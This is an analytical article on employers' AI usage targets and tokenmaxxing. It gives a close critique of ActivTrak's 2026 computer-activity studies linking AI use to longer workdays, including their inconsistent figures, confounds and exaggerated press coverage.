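# AI usage targets at work and the response to ActivTrak's study of longer workdays

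## AI usage targets, ActivTrak and the terms of the argument

An AI usage target is an employer's goal for how much its staff use artificial intelligence tools, such as chatbots like ChatGPT, word-processor assistants and coding agents. In early 2026 several large technology firms began ranking employees by how much AI they used, and reports soon followed of staff running pointless AI tasks to climb the rankings. On 29 October 2026 ActivTrak, an American company whose software monitors work on computers, published an analysis in which employees who used AI had workdays up to 90 minutes longer than those who did not. Its head of research said that AI usage could not be the whole goal.

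### What employers count

The simplest target is a share of employees, such as four in five opening the company's AI tool at least once a week. Other employers count licences or log-ins. ActivTrak's chief executive, Heidi Farris (2026), objects to both in *ActivTrak CEO*, a commentary for Fortune. She argues that such counts measure deployment and give little idea of how AI affects the work.

Some employers whose staff use AI heavily, especially to write software, count tokens. A token is the unit of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage, and is about three quarters of an English word. A model that reads a 3,000-word contract and writes a 300-word summary has processed roughly 4,400 tokens. An agent that rereads files as it works through a large program can process millions. The count rises with the amount of text, regardless of what the text is for.

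Token counts often appear on leaderboards, where colleagues can see who has used the most tokens. People may compete even if their employer hasn't set a target or created the leaderboard. Munis (2026) described one at Meta that an employee had created independently. Gergely wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that developers at large companies were burning tokens to hit usage metrics "which they treat as targets".

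For an individual employee, the most serious form of AI usage target is a line in a performance review. In June 2026 SHRM, a professional body for human-resources managers, quoted Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, who expected informal leaderboards to turn quickly into team objectives and then into rated skills. Paul bet that within 12 months "demonstrates AI fluency" would appear in a meaningful share of large employers' review forms, based on some count of usage. Six months later, Cawley (2026) reported in the TechRadar article *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* that bosses now call AI an appraisal issue. This doesn't confirm Paul's bet, because an appraisal could assess what someone achieved with AI rather than how often they opened it.

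The difference between those two appraisal questions recurs throughout this subject. A usage measure counts AI activity (users, minutes, sessions, tokens) but not what the activity achieved. An outcome measure records what work achieves, such as cases resolved, errors, cost, revenue or customer satisfaction. Farris gives an example from inside ActivTrak. When the company's bill from the AI developer Anthropic rose, its operations team investigated and found employees routinely using the newest and most powerful model to rewrite customer emails. Those employees were doing well by a usage measure, but the bill could not show whether the customers got better emails.

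AI usage is easy to count because vendors already record it. They need log-in records to run accounts and token counts to write invoices, so a figure for every employee exists before any manager asks for it, and the unit is the same for the legal department as for the sales team. Results are much harder to measure. The benefit of a well-drafted contract may be a dispute avoided years later. A good sales quarter may be partly due to AI, a price cut or a rival's troubles. Measures of results also vary with the work, so cases resolved per day is sensible for a call centre but useless for a research laboratory.

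In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, an essay for the software research group DORA, Conaway (2026) attributes the habit to the difficulty of valuing a new technology, which leads the industry to count whatever is easiest to count. Wesley Paterson, a management consultant whom SHRM interviewed, is more critical of managers, saying that leaders who do not know which outcomes matter "measure what is easy to see". Better ways to measure that value would help with the problem Conaway describes, but they would do little for the managers Paterson describes, who first have to decide what they want.

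Employers also have reasons for usage targets beyond convenience. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* explains the reasoning that staff who are pushed to experiment become skilled and comfortable with the tools sooner, and that one of them may find a use that is very valuable to the company. Employers also have to overcome reluctance. Conaway cites a DORA finding that about 30% of software developers trust AI output only a little or not at all. Although Paul is critical, he distinguishes between whether people are using a tool, which is about adoption, and a figure such as tokens per quarter, which he regards as a performance metric. A company that has just paid for 10,000 licences has good reason to ask about adoption. The problems he describes begin when the answer affects pay or promotion.

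Usage targets can lead to tokenmaxxing, which means using AI more to score well on a usage measure, whatever the use achieves. The word is new and its meaning varies. Fortune (2026) used it in May for employers' practice of rewarding the heaviest users, while SHRM uses it for employees who consume as many tokens as they can to signal productivity and commitment. It is better to keep the word for what employees do, because rewarding usage may or may not cause that behaviour, and using one word for both would obscure whether it does.

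### Time saved, hours worked, output per hour and profit

People arguing about AI at work often confuse four quantities: the time AI saves on a task, the hours a person works, their output per hour, and the employer's profit. These can move in opposite directions, as a made-up case shows.

An analyst on a fixed salary writes four reports in an eight-hour day, and each report earns the employer $300. An AI tool that costs $20 a day cuts the time per report from two hours to an hour and a half. This half-hour saving per report is the same in all three cases with AI below.

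| What the analyst does | Reports | Hours worked | Reports per hour | Change in daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | none |
| Uses AI, writes four reports and goes home | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | down $20 |
| Uses AI and writes six reports | 6 | 9 | 0.67 | up $580 if clients buy all six; down $20 if they buy four |
| Uses AI, writes four reports, then spends three hours on extra messages and checking | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | down $20 |

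The analyst who goes home after six hours and the one who stays for nine to write six reports have the same output per hour. A longer day is therefore no evidence, by itself, of lower productivity, or of higher. Nor does productivity guarantee profit: the employer of the analyst who leaves early has a workforce one third more productive and is $20 a day worse off, because it sells no more reports and now has an AI bill. (The analyst, of course, has gained two hours, which appear nowhere in the accounts.)

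Surveys mostly ask about time saved. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, reports that a third of workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. All three analysts with AI could truthfully give that answer. In June, the consultancy BCG (2026) reported that 42% of frontline employees who use AI regularly say they save a full workday or more each week. It went beyond time saved by adding that most organisations have not learned to turn that time into value.

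ActivTrak instead uses activity data, which are software records of which applications an employee uses and when. Unlike surveys, these records don't depend on people remembering and judging their own time. They measure hours worked much better than they measure anything else in the table, but still only loosely. The 90-minute figure refers to workday span, the time from a person's first recorded activity in a day to the last, including breaks. Someone who takes two hours off in the afternoon and makes them up in the evening has a longer span but works the same number of hours. Activity data can also show that the analyst had a document open for an hour and a half, but not whether the resulting report was any good.

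### ActivTrak and its interest

ActivTrak's software runs in the background while employees work. According to the company's *AI Insights That Show the Real Impact on Work*, the software records hours worked, use of applications and websites, and whether employees follow their schedules and rules about where they work. It also detects AI tools, including those built into other programs. For example, it lists the use of Google's Gemini model in Google Docs as "Google Docs (Gemini)". A dashboard labels each tool as approved or not approved by the employer.

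Employers buy this software, which records their staff. ActivTrak (2026) reports having more than 9,500 customer organisations, and its annual workplace report draws on data from small and large firms in sectors including finance, insurance, law, construction and engineering. The company markets its software to senior executives and to operations, finance and human-resources departments. They can use it to plan headcount, reconcile time sheets with bills, or check whether staff are following a return-to-office policy.

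The ActivTrak Productivity Lab is the company's research and advisory division. It analyses pooled customer data, publishes the results, and helps customers, partners and consultancies act on them. Gabriela Mauch heads the Lab and is also ActivTrak's chief customer officer, so she is responsible for both the research and customer relations.

ActivTrak has a commercial interest in employers concluding that AI usage is the wrong target, because those who do are more likely to buy AI Insights, its product for measuring AI's effect on work. It sells the product on the claim that most organisations can see AI usage but few can measure whether it improves performance. The Lab was already warning of an "AI measurement gap" in March 2026, and Farris made the case against counting licences and log-ins in August, so the October remark continued an established sales message. This doesn't make the recorded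 times wrong, but it is a reason to examine which comparisons the Lab chose to publish and how it worded them. But AI Insights also counts AI users and grades them by how much they use AI, which is what an employer with a usage target needs. Its dashboard for AI's impact compares groups of staff by "utilization" and "core activity efficiency", which don't directly measure errors, revenue or customer satisfaction.

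### The October release and Mauch's remark

ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) came out on 29 October. Bloomberg's newsletter covered it on 2 November, with a comment from Mauch, and Gizmodo published Gil's *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* (2026) the next day. Mike Moore's TechRadar article *'The goal can't simply be AI usage'* (2026), whose headline opens with a quotation from Mauch, appeared on 4 November, as did Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). Futurism published Wilkins's *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (2026) on 8 November, and outlets were still reporting the study in the middle of the month.

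A later article, *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (Sugue, 2026), quotes Mauch's remark in full. "For leaders, the goal can't simply be AI usage," she said, adding that they need to treat usage as a means to "measurable gains in productivity, efficiency and business performance".

TechRadar's headline kept only the opening of Mauch's remark, which on its own can sound like a warning against AI. Mauch named the results that AI use should produce, but she did not tell employers to use less of it. Shorter hours were not among those results, so an employer could follow her advice fully and be content with a longer working day, provided the gains appeared.

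Critics of usage targets argue more broadly that an employer who treats AI usage as the measure of success will get more AI usage, and may also get longer working hours. Because usage doesn't measure what the work achieves, the employer can pay for the extra AI without getting better results and not know it.

ActivTrak's analysis can support only part of this. Its researchers grouped employees by how much they used AI, as Sugue describes, and compared the length of their workdays. They did not compare employers with usage targets to employers without them.

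## What ActivTrak's computer-activity data shows

ActivTrak's October study covers 9,140 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information, at 467 companies from 1 April to 25 September 2026. It includes about 20 employees per company, compared with roughly 147 in the study ActivTrak published in March, so the researchers probably used only a small part of the staff the software monitors. Sugue and Tech Times, who give the fullest accounts of the results, do not explain how ActivTrak chose these employees. They could be a cross-section of each company or a single team already trying out AI.

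### How ActivTrak sorted employees and defined after-hours work

The researchers grouped people by how much they used generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Heavy users spent more than 45 minutes a day on it, in at least five sessions. Regular users spent 10 to 45 minutes, light users less than 10, and non-users none. Someone who uses a chatbot for an hour a day in two sessions fits none of these groups, because that is too much time for a regular user and too few sessions for a heavy one.

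Because the groups are sorted by minutes of AI use, some link between heavy use and long days is built into them. Someone who is at the computer for nine hours has more chance to reach 45 minutes of AI use than someone who is there for six, even if both turn to AI equally often.

On weekdays, ActivTrak counted productive screen time before an employee's scheduled start or after the scheduled end as after-hours work. On weekends, it counted productive screen time only if it totaled less than two hours, because a longer stretch might be part of someone's normal schedule. This rule also leaves out much of the weekend work that people worry about. For example, an employee who spends five hours catching up on a Sunday adds nothing to the after-hours count. In ActivTrak's March report, the average Saturday worker logged 4 hours 37 minutes of productive time in 2025, well over the two-hour limit.

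| Measure | AI users | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday span | 8.4 to 9.1 hours | 7.6 hours (non-users) | 48 to 90 minutes longer |
| After-hours work per day | heavy users | non-users | 18 minutes more |
| After-hours share | 32.3% (heavy users) | 31.9% (non-users) | 0.4 points higher |
| Application switches per hour | 1.1 (heavy users) | 0.95 (non-users) | 0.15 more |
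| Average uninterrupted focus session | 37.8 minutes (heavy users) | 48.2 minutes (light users) | 10.4 minutes shorter |
| Share of work time in formal meetings | 3% (heavy users) | 5% (non-users) | 2 points lower |

### Longer spans and 18 after-hours minutes

AI users' workday spans were 11% to 20% longer than non-users', depending on the group. Because ActivTrak rounded the published spans to a tenth of an hour, the 90-minute difference in the title of its release could be anywhere from 84 to 96 minutes.

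Tech Times notes that the span of a workday is not the same as hours of active work, but Wilkins called the span an "active workday." Wilkins also applied the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours only to heavy AI users, while Sugue, Gil and Tech Times all give it for AI users in general. None of those three says which group either figure belongs to. The after-hours figures give some reason to doubt that the heavy users had the 9.1-hour days.

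If heavy users had the longest days, ActivTrak's after-hours percentages must be shares of something other than the workday's span. Non-users had a span of 7.6 hours (456 minutes), and 31.9% of that is about 145 minutes. If heavy users had a span of 9.1 hours (546 minutes), 32.3% of it would be about 176 minutes. The difference would be 31 minutes, but ActivTrak reported 18, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. The percentages are most likely shares of productive screen time, because ActivTrak defined after-hours work in those terms.

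About a third of each group's time was after hours, so the heavy users' 18 extra minutes after hours imply roughly 50 extra minutes in total. If that total is productive screen time, and the heavy users' workday spans really were 90 minutes longer, then about 40 of the 90 minutes were breaks, idle time or time in applications that don't count as productive.

Heavy users may instead have had the 8.4-hour span. Applying the shares to the spans then gives 17 extra minutes, and rounding could explain the difference from 18. In that case, light or regular users had the longest days, and hours did not rise steadily with AI use. The published figures fit either reading, so the 90 minutes can't be attributed to heavy users without more detail from ActivTrak.

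The shares are surprisingly high. A 7.6-hour span would fit inside a nine-to-five schedule, yet nearly a third of non-users' work fell outside their scheduled hours. Many of the schedules in the software probably did not match people's agreed hours. An employer might enter nine to five for everyone, including staff who prefer to start early. According to the March report, the average employee's first activity in 2025 came at 7:48 a.m. If that person were scheduled to start at nine, the first 72 minutes of their day would count as after-hours work, even if they left at four. Time zones could have a similar effect, and ActivTrak acknowledged in March that converting them might have distorted some weekend start and end times.

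So the 18 minutes may have little to do with working at home in the evening. Errors in the schedules would matter less if they affected heavy users and non-users equally, but they may not, since flexible hours may well be more common in the jobs where people use AI most. Tech Times more safely concludes from the almost equal shares that heavy users' longer days account for much of their extra after-hours time. Heavy users did not shift a noticeably larger part of their work outside the schedule.

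### Switching, focus and meetings

Heavy users switched applications 0.15 times an hour more than non-users, or about one extra switch every 6.7 hours, which is roughly one per working day. Tech Times gives the difference as 15.2%, which is correct but sounds more serious. Heavy users may also have had longer days. If they had the 9.1-hour span, and the hourly rates apply to the whole span, they made about ten switches a day and non-users about seven.

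Both rates are oddly low. Anyone who leaves a document to answer an email and then returns has switched twice, and most office workers do this more than once a day. ActivTrak must have been counting something rarer than a change of window, perhaps a move between larger blocks of work. Without its definition of a switch, it is hard to judge whether an extra one takes a few seconds or breaks the worker's concentration.

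The comparison group is different for focus sessions. Heavy users' sessions were 22% shorter than light users', but the press accounts give no figure for non-users. Mauch nevertheless said AI contributes to "shorter focus sessions". If non-users' sessions lasted 50 minutes, that would suggest that using AI at all goes with less focus, but they might have lasted only 35 minutes, which would not.

Meetings took up 3% of heavy users' time, compared with 5% for the comparison group. Applied to workday spans of 9.1 and 7.6 hours, those shares come to about 16 and 23 minutes a day. The seven-minute difference would offset little of the 90-minute gap between the spans. It may also have nothing to do with AI, since the kinds of staff who use AI heavily may attend fewer meetings anyway.

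### The "swivel-chair tax"

The differences were much larger when ActivTrak compared ways of reaching AI. Employees who used AI embedded in their main work application averaged 0.6 switches an hour, while those who opened it in a browser made between 1.7 and 4.2. ActivTrak called the extra effort a possible "swivel-chair tax", after an old complaint about office staff having to turn from one computer system to another to copy information by hand. For example, a customer-service agent might paste a complaint into a chatbot, ask for a reply and paste that reply into the customer's record.

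Sugue reports that browser users switched more than four times as often as non-users. This is true only at the top of the range for browser users, where 4.2 is 4.4 times the non-users' 0.95. The bottom of the range, 1.7, is less than twice the non-users' figure. Embedded users switched about a third less often than people who used no AI, so it is difficult to treat switching as a drawback of AI in general.

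The heavy users averaged 1.1 switches an hour, between the rate for embedded tools (0.6) and the lowest rate for browser tools (1.7). If those rates hold among heavy users, more than half of them must have been using embedded tools, which are common in software development.

ActivTrak found a similar pattern when it compared two jobs. Software engineers, who were more likely to use embedded AI, switched 0.6 times an hour and spent 78.5% of their active time in their core coding tools. Operations managers, who relied more on browser tools, switched 1.1 times an hour, rising to 4.1 in periods of heavy coordination, and spent 75.5% of their active time in their core applications.

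The engineers' rate matches the rate for embedded AI, and the managers' rate at busy times almost matches the top of the browser range. The difference between the tools may therefore largely reflect the difference between the jobs. An engineer can stay in a code editor for most of a morning. A manager coordinating a delivery has to check stock in one system, message a supplier in another and update a schedule in a third, and this was true before chatbots. Despite their switching, the managers spent only three percentage points less of their time in core applications, or about 13 minutes in seven active hours.

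Sugue concludes that how a company deploys AI may matter as much as how many people adopt it. This is plausible, and employers could test it cheaply by giving half the people in one job an embedded tool and the other half a browser tool. ActivTrak's figures don't come from such a comparison.

### The March 2026 report: two samples, two stories

In March, ActivTrak (2026) published its annual State of the Workplace report, based on more than 443 million hours of activity. The report contains some of the company's most negative findings about AI and some of its most positive findings about work, and the two sets of findings come from different groups of people.

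The positive findings come from the main sample of 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies, whose computer activity ActivTrak's software recorded between 2023 and 2025. In that time the average workday shortened by 2%, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes, while productive hours rose by 5% to 6 hours 36 minutes. The share of employees at risk of burnout fell by 22%, to 5%. These figures compare earlier years with later ones, and the sample includes people who never used AI.

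ActivTrak measures burnout risk by hours, counting employees who spend more than three quarters of the year well above their employer's daily goal for productive hours. Raising the goal would lower the reported risk even if nobody worked less. An employee who is exhausted by difficult customers but works normal hours would not be counted.

ActivTrak studied 10,584 employees at 376 companies, comparing each person's activity in the 180 days before they adopted AI with the 180 days after. Time in email rose by 104%, in chat and messaging by 145%, and in business management tools by 94%. Every category of work that ActivTrak measured rose by between 27% and 346%. The company called the data "unambiguous" and concluded that "AI does not reduce workloads."

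Comparing people with their own past is a better design than comparing AI users with non-users, because someone who always works long hours does so both before and after adopting AI. But people often start using AI when something else changes, such as a promotion or a new project, which can also increase their email. Tracking similar non-users over the same dates would have helped separate the effect of AI from the effects of these other changes, but ActivTrak reports no such comparison group for these categories.

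The increases are also too large to take at face value. If every category rose by at least 27% and the categories covered all productive work, an employee who started at the average of 6 hours 36 minutes a day would have reached at least 8 hours 23 minutes. Productive hours in the main sample rose by only 19 minutes in three years. The categories might cover only part of the day, or start from very low levels (email could double from five minutes to ten). ActivTrak might also have had fewer days of records from before adoption. If it added up total hours, an employee who joined the company 90 days before trying ChatGPT would seem to have doubled their time in every category. ActivTrak gives percentages without the minutes, so readers cannot check these explanations.

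In the same list, the 5% rise in collaboration time looks especially odd beside the 145% rise in chat and messaging, which ActivTrak counts as part of collaboration. Unless other collaboration activities fell, both figures can be right only if chat initially made up at most about 3% of collaboration time. More probably, ActivTrak calculated the two figures differently. The direction of the before-and-after result is more reliable than its size.

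Some press accounts combined the two samples. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees*, described the growth in email and chat among AI adopters and said people had given up deep-thinking time to fit it in, citing a 9% fall in the length of focus sessions. That fall is an average for the whole main sample, including people who didn't use AI. Futurism's *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever* made a similar link but cited the 9% drop in AI users' focused time instead.

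*AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), ActivTrak's press release for its March report, states that AI users' daily focused time fell by 23 minutes, while non-users' barely changed. Across all employees, focused time fell by only four minutes between 2023 and 2025, although 80% of them were using AI by the end of that period. ActivTrak does not explain the difference, but the two figures may cover different periods or different people.

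### The 7 to 10% "sweet spot"

The March report also contains ActivTrak's best-known advice on how much AI to use. The researchers pooled data from 2023 to 2025 and sorted employees by the share of working hours they spent in AI tools. Those who spent 7 to 10% had the highest productivity, at 95%. Only 3% of AI users were in that range, and 57% spent less than 1%.

The sweet spot of seven to ten per cent of screen time is about 29 to 42 minutes a day. ActivTrak reports that employees spent 95% of their screen time in productive applications, so the average 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time implies just under seven hours at the screen. On October's scale, an employee in the sweet spot would usually be a regular user, and heavy use starts at 45 minutes.

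ActivTrak gives a productivity score of 95% for the group in the sweet spot for AI use, but it also reports that the workforce as a whole spends 95% of its screen time in productive applications. If both figures measure that share, the group beats the average by less than one percentage point, or about four minutes a day. If the score measures something else, ActivTrak does not define it. On this evidence, employers have little reason to steer staff towards 35 minutes of AI use a day, even if the AI use did produce the score.

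### The summer 2026 stages of AI use

By July ActivTrak was grouping employees differently, by stage of AI use. Its *Only 2% of Workforce Has Reached the Stage Where AI Transforms Workflows* (2026) covers 120,620 employees at 1,009 organisations, whom the company followed from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Employees at stage 1 ask AI questions but do not hand work to it. At stage 2 they have it draft text or do routine tasks, and they check everything it produces. At stage 3 AI carries out several steps of a workflow, while the employee sets the goal and approves the result.

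Software that records application use cannot observe any of this directly. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) bases its working definitions on how often people use AI and on "dwell time", the share of active time they spend inside an AI application. Stage 3 requires frequent daily use and a dwell time above 10%. These criteria fit poorly with the idea behind the stage. An employee who gives an AI agent a long job, does something else for two hours and then approves the result has delegated more than one who chats with a bot all morning, but would have a lower dwell time.

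| Stage | Share of employees | In "healthy utilization" | Average workday span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users (stage 0) | 57.4% | 69.2% | not given |
| 1, research assistance | 26.8% | not given | not given |
| 2, task execution | 13.9% | 75% | 7 h 5 min |
| 3, workflow integration | 2.0% | 69.4% | 6 h 46 min |

Farris concluded from these figures that a moderate level of AI use may be best for most employees. The fall from 75% to 69.4% is unlikely to be due to chance. With 2,369 people in Stage 3, the random error is about two percentage points either way, or somewhat more if many of them work for the same few companies.

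The fall in healthy utilization at stage 3 is harder to interpret. In the July release, healthy utilization means between four and nine productive hours a day, so an employee can fall outside that range by working too much or too little. ActivTrak does not report which was more common at stage 3. Stage 3 users had shorter spans than stage 2 users, so some of those outside the range may have had under four productive hours. If so, the fall would be weak evidence that deep AI use leads to overwork.

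Altemus concluded that "Deep integration drives shorter workdays." Three months later, Mauch told the press that AI contributes to longer ones. The two statements rest on different comparisons. Altemus compared stage 3 with stage 2, both groups of AI users, and found a gap of 19 minutes. Neither Altemus nor the July release gives a span for non-users. Days could be shortest among non-users, longest among people who use AI for tasks, and in between for the small group who use it most. October's after-hours figures would also fit that pattern if the heavy users had the 8.4-hour span.

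Farris also argued that employers should choose a target carefully because deep use lasts, writing that "almost no one who goes deep ever comes back". According to the July release, about 70% of stage 3 users stayed at that level from one quarter to the next. The other 30% fell back to stage 2 or lower, or dropped out of the count. Because stage 3 also grew from 1,739 people to 2,369 in a single quarter, roughly half of its members must have been new. Its averages therefore describe people who had just started working this way at least as much as people with settled habits.

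### Where the reports agree and where they conflict

ActivTrak had compared AI users and non-users before, in *Employees Are More Productive, Working Shorter Days With Increased Efficiency* (2025), which covers 218,900 employees and records from 2022 to 2024.

| Report | What ActivTrak compared | Result for working time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI users with non-users | workday 8 minutes longer |
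| March 2026, main sample | all employees, 2023 with 2025 | workday 9 minutes shorter, productive time 19 minutes longer |
| March 2026, smaller sample | the same people before and after adopting AI | more time in every category of work |
| Summer 2026 | AI users with non-users | productive time 17 minutes longer |
| Summer 2026 | stage 3 with stage 2 | workday 19 minutes shorter |
| October 2026 | AI users with non-users | workday 48 to 90 minutes longer |

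In every ActivTrak comparison of AI users with non-users, the AI users had more working time, and working time also rose in the before-and-after comparison. The results on focus are nearly as consistent. AI users had 27 minutes less focused time a day than non-users in the 2025 report, they lost 23 minutes in the March 2026 report, and heavy users had shorter sessions than light users in October. The four sets of records come from overlapping groups of customers, so they don't confirm the pattern independently, but it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

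The gap in workday length between AI users and other employees was 8 minutes in records that end in December 2024 and at least 48 minutes in records that begin in April 2026. Perhaps the gap really widened as the tools improved and people gave them more work. But ActivTrak also changed whom it studied and how it decided who was an AI user. The March 2026 report puts AI users at 80% of employees, and the summer analysis puts them at 43%. Both draw on the last quarter of 2025, so a fall in AI use doesn't explain the difference. Counting anyone who ever opened ChatGPT as an AI user adds many occasional users to that group, which makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the gap between them.

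ActivTrak also seems to have changed what it means by "workday span". The March report measures the workday from first activity to last, and its average workday is about two hours longer than its average productive time. In the July release, stage 3 users have a span of 6 hours 46 minutes, while all AI users average 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time. Unless stage 3 users were far below that average, they had about 12 minutes a day for lunch, breaks and everything else, so the July spans almost certainly leave out time that the March and October spans include. The figures for focus sessions are also inconsistent, averaging 13 minutes in the March report and 38 to 48 minutes in October.

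A note in ActivTrak's July release advises readers to compare its figures only within that report, and not with data the company published before or at the same time. The difference between July's 6 hours 46 minutes for the deepest AI users and October's 7 hours 36 minutes for non-users therefore does not show that deep AI use saves 50 minutes a day.

The 9-minute drop in the average workday in the March report does not contradict the October finding, because a gap between two groups can exist while everyone's hours fall. But the drop does limit what one can infer from that finding. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of employees using AI rose by 27 percentage points. If AI use added 48 minutes to each new user's day, this rise would have lengthened the average workday by about 13 minutes, and something else would have had to shorten it by 22. With the 8-minute gap from the 2025 report, the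 effect would be about two minutes, small enough for other changes in working habits to mask. And if the people who took up AI already worked long days, its spread could have left the average unchanged.

### Time in applications is not output

ActivTrak often describes its findings as though they showed how much people produce. The March report describes the rise in productive hours and the shorter workday as "more output in less time". ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), a summary of the report for customers, states that "Output is up." The July release treats AI users' 17 extra productive minutes as a link between AI and "overall productive output".

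ActivTrak defines productive time as time spent in productive applications and websites, so it measures an input to work. It can fall when AI saves time and rise when AI's mistakes create extra work. If an accountant uses AI to finish a two-hour monthly reconciliation in one hour, her productive time falls by an hour unless she fills that hour with other work. If the AI makes a mistake that takes her another three hours to find, the reconciliation takes four hours and her productive time rises by two.

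The October measures have the same weakness. An engineer can spend 78.5% of the day in a coding application either building a feature that customers want or repairing one that an AI tool broke. To find out what AI users accomplished in their longer days, ActivTrak would have needed records that its software does not collect, such as the cases those 9,140 people closed, the errors they made and the work they had to redo.

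## How ActivTrak and the press explained the longer workdays

ActivTrak's software records when people use their computers, but not why they stay at them, so the data couldn't explain the October result. Mauch and the press soon offered several explanations. Which one is right matters to employers, because a target that raises AI use may also add hours if AI adds to people's work, but might not change anyone's hours if busy people simply like AI.

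### Mauch's explanation

According to Gil, Mauch said in the October release that AI may speed up tasks but "contributes to longer workdays". This is a causal claim, since it implies that the days would have been shorter without AI. ActivTrak is more careful in its web page summary of the release, where it offers only to show how AI usage "relates to" workday length.

The company had mixed correlational and causal wording before. In July, ActivTrak wrote that deep AI use "may correlate with work efficiency rather than overwork", while Altemus, writing about the same data, said such use "drives" shorter days. In 2025, ActivTrak more tentatively described AI users' slightly longer days as "possibly reflecting" more collaboration and task-switching.

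Mauch told Bloomberg that the days were longer because, in a productivity-driven economy, "if we get some, we want more." She had said something similar to the Wall Street Journal about the March data. According to Futurism, she argued that AI creates efficiency but something else immediately takes up the capacity it frees.

Filling the time AI frees doesn't by itself lengthen the workday, though. If AI saves an accountant an hour a day and she spends that hour on other work, she goes home at the same time as before. To work 90 minutes longer, she would have to take on two and a half hours of new work. So Mauch's remark to the Journal could explain why AI doesn't shorten the workday, but only her remark to Bloomberg could explain why the workday gets longer.

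It is also unclear who "we" refers to. A manager who sees the accountant finish early might give her more clients, a decision the manager can reverse. Or the accountant might take on the extra work herself because AI has made it easier to start, and dropping a usage target would do little to change that.

In *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*, Newport places the March data in a longer pattern. He argues that email, mobile computing and video-conferencing were each supposed to speed up annoying tasks but left people busier without increasing their high-value work. He thought ActivTrak's study notable because it followed the same people before and after they started using AI. That design can help show whether people got busier, but not whether they produced more high-value work.

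### Did the long days come first?

Gil was more cautious than Mauch and gave three possible explanations. People who already work long hours may be more likely to adopt AI, AI may encourage people to take on more work, or sorting through poor AI output may take extra time. Tech Times also said that the long days may have come first and that the analysis does not establish that AI causes longer hours.

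Some of ActivTrak's own material supports the idea that AI users differed from non-users before they adopted AI. The company wrote in its March report that "high-performing employees are adopting it and doing more". It gave no figures for their earlier performance, but if the description is right, comparing AI users with non-users partly means comparing strong performers with everyone else.

The July data also fit this explanation. AI users had 17 more productive minutes a day than their colleagues, and this gap barely changed over three quarters. Altemus took this as proof that the gains were structural, but the gap would be just as steady if AI users had always worked 17 minutes longer.

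Where people work could also affect the length of their workdays. ActivTrak found in March that people who split a day between home and the office had the least productive time but the longest workdays, at 9 hours 45 minutes, about an hour longer than the average for all employees. If these people are also more likely to use AI, a comparison that ignores location will attribute some of their commuting time to AI.

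Non-users' workdays may also only look short, a possibility Gil does not mention. The recorded workday starts with the first activity on a person's computer, so an account manager who visits clients from nine until half past ten, then works at a desk until six, has a recorded workday of only seven and a half hours. She has also had less opportunity to use a chatbot than a colleague who spent all day at a desk.

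The overall average gives some reason to take this seriously. The average workday in the March report was 8 hours 44 minutes, which falls within October's range for AI users. The non-users, at 7.6 hours, were the unusual group. The samples differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that copycat headlines about exhausted AI users were premature.

There is less evidence about checking poor output. ActivTrak reported in July that over 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next. That would be surprising if AI usually took more of their time than it saved, but it isn't good evidence that AI helps, because an employer's usage target could keep people using a tool that slows them down.

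### From "longer than non-users" to "extra"

Wilkins made the strongest claims about the study. He wrote that "workers who've been forced to adopt AI tools" were becoming less efficient over time, and suggested that employers might be using AI as an excuse to demand more labour. ActivTrak's October figures don't show any of this. They don't separate people who chose AI from people whose employers required it, and they don't include the measure of output needed to calculate efficiency. They also don't show a trend, because they compare groups over a single period of about six months.

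Wilkins's smaller errors also make the result look worse. He called the span an "active workday" and attributed the full range for AI users to heavy users. He also described after-hours work as "billable time", although ActivTrak did not report whether anyone billed for it.

The next day, InternetUA's *ШІ не звільняє від роботи, а додає її* (2026), a Ukrainian article whose title means "AI does not free people from work but adds to it", repeated Wilkins's errors about the active workday and the heavy users. It also changed "up to 90 minutes" to an average of 90 minutes. The average for all AI users must be lower than that, because at least one group of them had days only 48 minutes longer than non-users'.

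The headlines also shifted from comparing people to describing an effect. ActivTrak's own headline compares AI users with non-users. Moore's headline in TechRadar describes people who use AI as "working up to 90 minutes extra every day", which a reader could easily take to mean 90 minutes more than they used to work. The summary line under it is "Is AI really saving you time at work?", but the length of a workday can't show whether AI saves time.

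Sugue's headline goes further, stating that AI use "lengthens" workdays. The article mostly describes links between AI use and working patterns, and focuses more on how companies deploy the tools. Sugue argues that repeatedly switching between systems can offset AI's gains, and that AI built into existing software appears less likely to interrupt concentration.

Switching probably explains little of the difference in hours, though the advice may still be good for choosing software. If the hourly rates held all day, heavy users switched only two or three more times a day than non-users. Each of those switches would have to add 24 to 32 minutes to account for the longer workdays. ActivTrak could test the idea better by comparing the workdays of people who use embedded AI with those of people who use browser-based AI, but the press accounts give only the two groups' switching rates.

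### How self-selection can produce an hour's difference

AI users can have much longer workdays than their colleagues even if AI has no effect on anyone's hours. At a hypothetical company, 100 consultants work 9.2 hours a day and 100 payroll staff work 7.5. AI is useful for writing client presentations, so 80 of the consultants use it, compared with 20 of the payroll staff.

| Group | Consultants | Payroll staff | Average workday |
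|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 80 | 20 | 8.86 hours |
| Non-users | 20 | 80 | 7.84 hours |

The AI users' average is (80 × 9.2 + 20 × 7.5) ÷ 100, or about 8.9 hours. For non-users the same calculation gives about 7.8. The difference of about an hour a day comes entirely from the mix of jobs. Consultants who use AI work the same hours as consultants who don't, and the same is true among payroll staff.

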